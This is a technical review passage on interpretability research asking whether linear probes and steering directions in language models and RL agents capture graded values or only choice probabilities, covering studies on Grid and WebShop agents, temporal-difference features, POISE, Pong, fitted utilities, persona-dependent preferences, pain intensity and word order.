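If the activations contain a correct ranking, strengthening it might improve the agent's choices. Luo and colleagues first tried adding the probe's direction to the activations, scaled to produce a chosen change in the probe's output. This hardly changed the log-odds of the agent's choice at any layer. Larger steps along the same direction helped at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

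They then learned a direction from natural changes in value, a method they call *Natural Value Transport*. For Grid, they made pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked, and fitted a linear map from the changes in the probe's four predicted distances to the changes in activations. For WebShop, they related the difference between two products' activations to the difference in their estimated rewards. Adding the resulting directions shifted the log-odds towards the better-ranked action more consistently, mainly in late layers. Random directions of the same length didn't reproduce this pattern, and neither did versions that scrambled the link between value and activations.

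The model may still use value even though editing along the probe's direction has a weak effect. Suppose one unit holds the sum of the value and nine other features, and nine more units each hold one of those features. The best probe for the value subtracts the nine units from the first. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.1 to the first unit and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others. If later layers read only the first unit, they receive a tenth of the intended change, whereas an increase of 1 in the value itself would raise that unit by 1.

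*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) discusses this objection for beliefs. If a distributed representation controls the action and the probe direction matches only part of it, a weak effect may come from the poor match rather than from a failure to use the belief. The paper replies that the model still fails to use an accurate estimate that is easy to read from its activations. This reply also supports Luo and colleagues' claim that their agents make poor use of available information, but it doesn't settle whether that information takes the form of a value before the probe reads it.

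The success of the natural direction is also ambiguous. Marking a cell as blocked changes the map and the local feedback in the prompt, and probably also which move the model is inclined to make. The change recorded in late layers may therefore include the change in log-odds itself, and adding that back would shift the choice. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their edited prompts may change more than value. Using only pairs of prompts in which the obstacle changed the values but not the model's log-odds would rule out this explanation. The objection applies less to WebShop, because the agents' preferences there were almost unrelated to which product was better.

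In a final experiment, the probe selected an action at each step and the natural direction pushed the agent towards it:

| Task and model | Episodes | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 100 | 14% success | 30% success | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 100 | 58% success | 64% success | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 100 | 59% success | 68% success | 37.3% |
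| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 671 | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS | 503 | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 454 | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward | 55.1% |

All six results improved, but an increase from 58 to 64 successes on 100 maps could easily be chance. The Grid controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the probe's best legal move, which may account for some of the gain. The probe ranked a best move first in about 98% of situations for Qwen 7B, yet steering raised that model's success to only 30%, so the direction evidently gives limited control over the choice. The improvements support using the probe's ranking to guide an agent, which requires the probe to order moves correctly but not to measure the size of the value gap between them.

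### Action values learned from rewards in the prompt

Luo and colleagues calculated the values themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* instead looks for values that the language model Llama 3 70B might learn from the rewards in its prompt. The study has two targets. One is the action value of each option. The other is the *temporal-difference error*, the mismatch that Q-learning tries to shrink:

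error = reward + discount × value of the best next action − value expected before

Suppose an agent expected 4 points from going left. The move earns 0 points and leads to a place where the best action is worth 6. With the study's discount of 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, so the agent should raise its value for going left.

In the study's main task, Llama twice chose between left and right and received points only after the second choice. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes. A Q-learning model described Llama's choices better than a model that valued only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated frequent actions.

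The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers and looked for the features that correlated most with each target. The best feature for the temporal-difference error had a correlation of 0.58, accounting for about a third of the variation. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation to zero didn't make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

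Choosing the best of thousands of features inflates the correlation, and learned values can also correlate with activations that simply drift over a long prompt, as they can with drifting neurons. In a second task, Llama predicted the next move of a Q-learning agent on a 5 × 5 grid from the agent's previous moves and rewards. The features correlated more strongly with that agent's values than with those of an agent trained on random rewards. This check is similar to comparing a neuron with values from another session, but it is only partial because values learned from random rewards may also drift differently.

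A reviewer suggested that Llama might just look up what the agent did in its best episode so far. On the small grid, where every episode starts in the same cell, this rule predicts nearly the same moves as Q-learning. The researchers therefore used a 7 × 7 grid with random starting cells, and the results are good evidence against Llama simply copying the best episode. The look-up rule's accuracy fell to about chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves, and Llama's features correlated more with action values than with the look-up rule.

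The study is weaker evidence that the features hold action values rather than choice probabilities. The researchers recorded activations at the word just before each action, such as "pick" or "go". At that point the model is about to name an action, so its activations must contain the log-odds of the possible actions, and these tend to rise and fall with the actions' values. The researchers didn't compare the features with Llama's own log-odds or use the value gap as a target.

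The temporal-difference feature is harder to explain as a choice probability. In example runs, it jumped both when Llama received an unexpected reward and when Llama reached an unexpected place. A learner that adjusts only its log-odds after each reward would not need a signal when a move leads somewhere valuable but earns nothing. However, a general surprise signal could produce some of the same jumps, and it would not have to be in units of reward.

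The researchers repeated most of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both models did worse than Llama on the two-choice task, but their features had similar correlations with values and errors. The models may have these features but make little use of them, as in Luo and colleagues' agents, or the correlations may not depend on successful learning.

### Probes for state value

Other studies use probes to predict how good a situation is overall rather than the gap between actions. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) use such a probe to train language models in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. Their method, POISE, needs an estimate of the average reward a model will earn on a given prompt. If the estimate is 0.7 and an answer earns a reward of 1, training credits that answer with the extra 0.3. Many training methods get the estimate from a critic that is itself a large model,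 or from many answers to the same prompt.

POISE's probe is a linear regression on the model's own hidden states. After the model writes an answer, the probe receives the average activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each word. It predicts the average reward of the model's *other* answers to that prompt, so detecting whether this answer is right isn't enough for it to predict well.

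Choi and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with the average reward over eight answers to new prompts. For Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.870 for the probe and 0.676 for a separate critic. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even perfect predictions would reach only 0.89, because an average over eight answers is noisy. Across four models and five datasets, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 comparisons. The critic was at a disadvantage because it received only the prompt, while the probe also had access to an attempted answer.

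The estimates were good enough to train with. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks after training with POISE, 57.2% with a separate critic, and 56.8% with DAPO, a strong method that used eight answers per prompt. POISE evaluates each answer using a prediction from a second, independent answer to keep the estimates from biasing training. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, dropping this precaution reduced the average score from 50.1 to 40.7.

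This is strong evidence that hidden states can predict a model's expected reward, but the rewards make it impossible to separate value from choice probability. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability p, the state value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The gap between the answers is always 1, so the probe's target is exactly the probability of choosing the correct answer. It makes sense, then, that the model's uncertainty about its words was a good predictor on its own. If some correct answers earned 10 and others 1, the state value would no longer always equal the probability.

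Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, also predict state value, but from individual neurons. They report that a small subset of neurons, called "value neurons", predicts it and that other "dopamine neurons" encode temporal-difference errors. The value neurons work across datasets and models, which suggests that state value may be less widely distributed than a probe on all the activations would imply. But these neurons also predict the model's confidence, so value is again hard to separate from the probability of success.

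A game agent's rewards needn't depend on giving a correct answer. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for state value in agents trained with PPO to play Pong. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks, so the actor shared no layers with the critic, which predicts value.

Their main method needs no value labels. Pong is zero-sum, so a situation worth 0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other. They showed the network each situation from both sides and trained a probe to give two outputs that sum to zero. A second term in the training loss kept it from always outputting 0. This worked in the late layers of the critic. In the actor, the probe instead detected which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.

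Those features satisfy the same rule. If a probe outputs 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side, its outputs for the two players always sum to zero, whoever is winning. A probe fitted to the critic's outputs recovered state value from the actor. But the critic gave mostly even values until the ball had passed a player, so the ball's position may have been enough to predict them. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration and didn't measure any probe's accuracy.

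Even an accurate state-value probe would reveal little about the gap in Pong. While the ball is far away, the paddle has time to correct a bad move, so the gap is close to 0 however good the position is. Once the ball has passed the paddle, the state value is very low and the gap is 0. The gap is large only briefly, when the next move determines whether the paddle reaches the ball. One reader of the study suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts and checking whether the probe's output changes as expected reward should. Also varying the time left to reach the ball would produce situations with similar state values but different gaps.

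## What do probes of language models' preferences measure?

In Grid, WebShop and Pong, the task defines a reward that researchers can calculate or sample, but no task defines how much more a language model values writing a story than solving an equation. Researchers who study such preferences infer values from the model's choices, then fit probes to those values. It's hard for such a probe to reveal anything beyond choice probabilities, because its target is derived from them.

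### How researchers fit a utility to choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models which of two situations they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%. They used 500 situations and sampled 20 answers for each pair they tested, 10 in each order. They then used the answers to estimate each situation's *utility*, a number that is higher for situations the model prefers more.

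Their method, a Thurstonian model, assumes that an option's utility varies randomly from one comparison to the next. It follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the language model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment:

probability of choosing option 1 = Φ((μ1 − μ2) / √(σ1² + σ2²))

The formula is the same as for a Thompson sampler, except that σ describes how much the choices vary rather than how much evidence the chooser has. The fitting procedure adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

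Suppose first that all options share one noise level, σ = 1. Then the formula can be turned round:

μ1 − μ2 = √2 × Φ⁻¹(choice probability)

The utility gap is a transformed choice probability, much as the score difference in a Bradley-Terry reward model is the log-odds of a label. Choice probabilities of 0.75, 0.95 and 0.99 give utility gaps of 0.95, 2.33 and 3.29. Fitting many pairs at once averages out sampling error, but it adds no second source of information about how strong the preferences are.

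The formula allows more if each option has its own σ. Take two tasks, X and Y, both with a mean utility of 0. X has a σ of 0.5 and Y has a σ of 2. Their rivals all have a σ of 0.5:

| Rival's mean utility | Probability of choosing the rival over X | Probability of choosing the rival over Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.83 |

A gap of 1 now goes with a choice probability of 0.92 in one case and 0.69 in the other. Researchers could therefore look for pairs with equal choice probabilities but different fitted gaps, and check whether a probe's output varies with the gap. But the fitting procedure estimates an option's σ only from how gradually its choice probability changes across the options it is compared with. If the probe's output did vary with the gap, that would show that activations predict the model's choices across many comparisons, not only in one pair, but the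 gap would still be estimated entirely from choices. The gap's unit is also arbitrary, since multiplying every μ and σ by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

If choices never vary, the scale of the fitted utilities depends on a penalty or stopping point, as with a reward model's scores, and only their order is meaningful. Even a single pair with unanimous answers provides little information about the size of the gap. A model that gives the same answer 20 times out of 20 could have any choice probability above about 0.86, which for σ = 1 means any gap from 1.5 upwards. This is a practical problem for capable models. GPT-4o favoured one option in 90.3% of its answers on average, which leaves about two dissenting answers in 20 for estimating the size of a gap.

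Those dissenting answers may also have little to do with value. Suppose a model's log-odds favour option A by 2 and whichever option comes first by 3. The model picks A 99% of the time when A comes first and 27% when it comes second, an average of 63%. Without the position bias, it would pick A 88% of the time. With σ = 1, the bias shrinks the fitted gap from 1.67 to 0.47.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. Moving an option within the menu could change the value a model seemed to attach to it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. The order of preference stayed fairly stable while its strength did not, so the order of fitted utilities is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

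Mazeika and colleagues also fitted linear probes that predict each situation's μ and σ from a model's hidden states. Accuracy was near chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and approached that of the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. But they scored the probes on predicting which option the model prefers, which depends only on the order of the utilities. They also point out that preferences alone determine only this order. The spacing between utilities comes from the assumption about noise.

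### Probes that read one task at a time

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied the same approach to tasks a model might carry out. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two requests at a time and let each model choose which to complete. The 6,000 requests included real user queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting utilities, they gave the model each request on its own and fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the request, before the model wrote anything.

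On new tasks, the probe's output correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of the probe's training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. They fitted the test utilities to a separate round of choices, so the probe couldn't benefit from chance errors shared by the training and test utilities.

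These high correlations can't show that the activations encode utilities rather than just ranks. If utilities are normally distributed, they correlate at 0.977 with the tasks' percentile ranks, so activations that encoded only each task's rank could support a higher correlation than either model's.

The model might also represent only what a task is about. If it prefers fiction to harmful requests, a probe can predict much of its preference from the topic. Gilg and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. They trained a linear probe to predict the same utilities from the encoder's output. The probes on both language models beat this baseline, by a wider margin on new topics.

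Because the prompt contains a single task, the model's activations can't include a comparison with the task that this one is later paired with. This is an advantage over WebShop, where both products appear in the same prompt. The result supports the view that the model computes a quantity for each option separately, rather than only when comparing options.

That quantity need not be a value, though. At the end of a request, the model is about to respond, so its activations must contain some information about whether it will comply or refuse. The probability of complying is a choice probability, and it is probably low for the harmful requests at the bottom of the ranking. Some evidence suggests that the probe measures more than the probability of complying. Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities and the probe for Gemma without the dataset of harmful requests, and the new direction had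 a cosine of 0.959 with the old one. They also tried instructions such as "you adore cheese", which change preferences among harmless tasks. On the tasks that an instruction targeted, changes in the probe's output correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The second result is good evidence that the probe's output shifts with the model's preferences, but they measured those preference shifts as changes in choice probability.

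### What steering Gemma changed

Gilg and colleagues then showed Gemma pairs of tasks and added the probe's direction to the activations at one task's words while subtracting it at the other's. Changes of up to 6% of the activations' usual size at a middle layer moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions had no effect. Gilg and colleagues picked the range of strengths after looking at the results, but such a large effect is unlikely to depend on that choice.

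This is strong evidence that the direction can control Gemma's choices, but this kind of steering can't show whether the direction represents values or log-odds. Steering only one task is more informative. With two harmless tasks, subtracting the direction from one could make Gemma reject it every time, while adding the direction made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. If Gemma simply subtracted one task's value from the other's, and equal steps along the direction changed value by equal amounts, raising a task's value should on average move choices as far as lowering it.

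Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, so its valuations are saturated. A quantity with a ceiling is more like a rating or a probability of acceptance than an open-ended amount of reward. However, later layers that process a graded value could also produce the ceiling.

In another experiment, they copied the activations at the end of a two-task prompt into a prompt with the same tasks in reverse order. Copying a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed the choice more than half the time. Steering worked best in earlier layers, 17 to 26, and on the words of the tasks. Gemma may therefore evaluate each task first and store a choice afterwards. Part of what it stores is just the position of the chosen task, since copying all layers into a prompt with two unrelated tasks still moved the choice to the other slot 31% of the time, compared with 84% when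 the tasks were the same.

Two other results limit what the steering experiment supports. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of choices unchanged, so Gemma can choose without it. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering changed the choice probability by only 0.06 for Qwen, versus 0.94 for Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. Qwen uses only some of its parts to process each word, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction.

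### The evil persona

A probe that reads only a task's content should rank tasks the same way whatever character the model plays. Gilg and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to play a cruel character who enjoys causing harm. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied an answer that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of the answer.

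| Gemma's persona | Probe on Gemma: harmful minus harmless | Probe on the text encoder: harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma reversed its ranking but the text-encoder probe didn't, which supports the view that Gemma's activations reflect how the current persona evaluates a task. But the reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied answer. The difference shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

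The probe also predicted the evil persona's own utilities with a correlation of 0.243, even though those utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. The probe therefore predicted them better than the assistant's preferences would, but it accounted for only about 6% of their variation. The transfer was close to zero when the researchers trained cruelty into Qwen's weights instead of prompting for it.

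The persona experiments separate evaluation from description, as intended, but not value from choice probability, because a persona that likes a task more also chooses it more often. They also can't show whether the evil persona likes harmful tasks as strongly as the assistant dislikes them, since the procedure fits each persona's utilities on a separate scale.

### Pain that changes in intensity while the choice stays the same

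In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) used a target that does not come from choices. Gemma-2-9B played a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. When the prompt did not mention pain, it picked 3 in all 50 samples. Another version of the prompt warned that picking 3 would bring momentary pain, either rated from 1 to 10 or labelled from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The model then picked 3 in none of the 500 samples with numbers and in 2 of the 400 with labels.

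A linear probe nevertheless predicted the numerical intensity from activations at the last word of the prompt, with an R-squared between 0.65 and 0.80 depending on the part of the network. For the labels, the rank correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. So the model avoided option 3 equally at a pain of 1 and a pain of 10, but its activations differed. This looks like a successful test with saturated choices, because the sampled choices have almost no variation that could predict intensity.

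The evidence is much weaker than it looks. The prompt states the intensity as a number, so the probe may detect only a trace of that number. Bianco and Shiller compared one of their probes with a baseline that only counts words, but that probe distinguished pain from pleasure and did not predict intensity. They also fitted and scored each probe on the same prompts, with only ten numerical levels of pain, so part of the fit may be chance. They make no claim about how the probes would perform on new prompts.

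It's also unclear how constant the choice was. If the model never picked option 3 in 50 samples at a given intensity, its probability of picking it could still have been as high as about 6%. The log-odds against option 3 would be 2.9 at a probability of 5% and 9.2 at 0.01%, so they could rise steeply with intensity without changing the sampled answers. In the paper's steering experiments, the log-odds of option 2 over option 3 averaged 1.25 before steering, which corresponds to a 78% preference for option 2, compared with 99% in the samples. The average was about the same for pain prompts alone. The activations may therefore come from a less certain choice than the samples suggest.

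Even a clean result would concern only one attribute of one option. A model could represent that the pain is 7 out of 10 without computing how much worse this makes option 3 than option 2. The steering results don't show whether the model computes this difference, because Bianco and Shiller steered along the direction from pain to pleasure, not one for intensity. At a late residual site they analysed, changes near zero had no measurable effect, and very large ones moved the log-odds by at most 1.6.

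### Preferences about word order

The word-order probe of Yang and colleagues also has a target that is independent of the model's choices. If p is the share of one order in their counts from web text, the target is its distance from an even split:

preference strength = |p − 0.5|

The target score is 0.4 for a phrase that writers order the same way 90% of the time and 0 for one with no usual order. The best linear probe on Qwen3-4B, at layer 14, reached a rank correlation of 0.576 with this score on phrases not used to fit it. A probe that used about 12 of the layer's 2,560 activations still reached 0.522.

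The target is graded, but it is also a choice probability, because it measures how often writers chose one order over the other. It saturates as probabilities do, so orders that writers use 99% and 99.9% of the time score 0.49 and 0.499, although their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. A model trained to predict text has an obvious reason to learn these frequencies, so a probe could decode them even if the model didn't value one order over the other.

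The probe's correlation may also come partly from recognising the language. Many of the Chinese and Japanese phrases have a nearly fixed order, while English preferences are less extreme. Yang and colleagues fitted the probe to all eight languages together. If they also calculated the correlation across languages, giving Chinese and Japanese phrases higher scores could raise it. Calculating the correlation within each language would remove this effect.

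Steering raises another doubt. Adding a direction for preference strength should make the model's preferences more extreme, and subtracting it should weaken them. But large additions pulled the probabilities of the two orders closer together. Subtracting the direction also weakened the preference for "men and women" in languages where the model had favoured that order. If both changes weaken preferences, they may just disrupt the model's computation. Steering with random directions of the same length would test this.

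### A measure of strength that doesn't come from noise

Mazeika et al. and Gilg et al. infer the size of a preference from how often the model changes its answer. The two independent targets are a number in the prompt and a frequency in human writing. A better target would measure how much a model prefers one option even when it always picks that option.

Lotteries can measure the relative sizes of value gaps. Suppose three tasks have fitted utilities of −1, 0.5 and 1. Researchers offer the model a choice between the middle task for certain and a lottery that gives the best task with probability q and the worst one otherwise. If the model values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, it should be indifferent when q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 0.5, which gives q = 0.75. If it instead becomes indifferent at q = 0.9, the middle task is much closer in value to the best one than the fitted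 utilities imply. Researchers need to know only which option the model prefers at each q, so the method works even if the model always gives the same answer to the same choice.

In a related test, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries as well as to their outcomes, then compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, correlating at −0.87 with scores on a general knowledge test. This is some evidence that the spacing of fitted utilities is meaningful in capable models, but the researchers did not use lotteries to test their probes.

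A lottery scale also reflects the model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models avoided risk, and a risk-averse model might place 50 dollars well above the midpoint between 0 and 100 dollars. The scale therefore measures utility rather than reward. This difference matters for money but less for tasks that have no unit of reward.

A second measure would be how much it takes to change the model's choice. In the pain game, researchers could raise the points for option 3 until the model chooses it despite the pain. If that took 5 points at one intensity and 50 at a higher one, the difference would show how much worse the stronger pain makes the option, even though the model avoids the option at both intensities with the original points. For Gilg and colleagues' tasks, the measure could be the number of extra tedious tasks that the model accepts to get the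 task it prefers.

Researchers could then apply a probe fitted to ordinary choices, without refitting it, to pairs in which the model always picks the same task but the size of the value gap, as measured by the lottery or the price, varies. If the probe's output grew with the gap and predicted it better than the model's log-odds alone, that would be evidence of a graded preference beyond choice probability.
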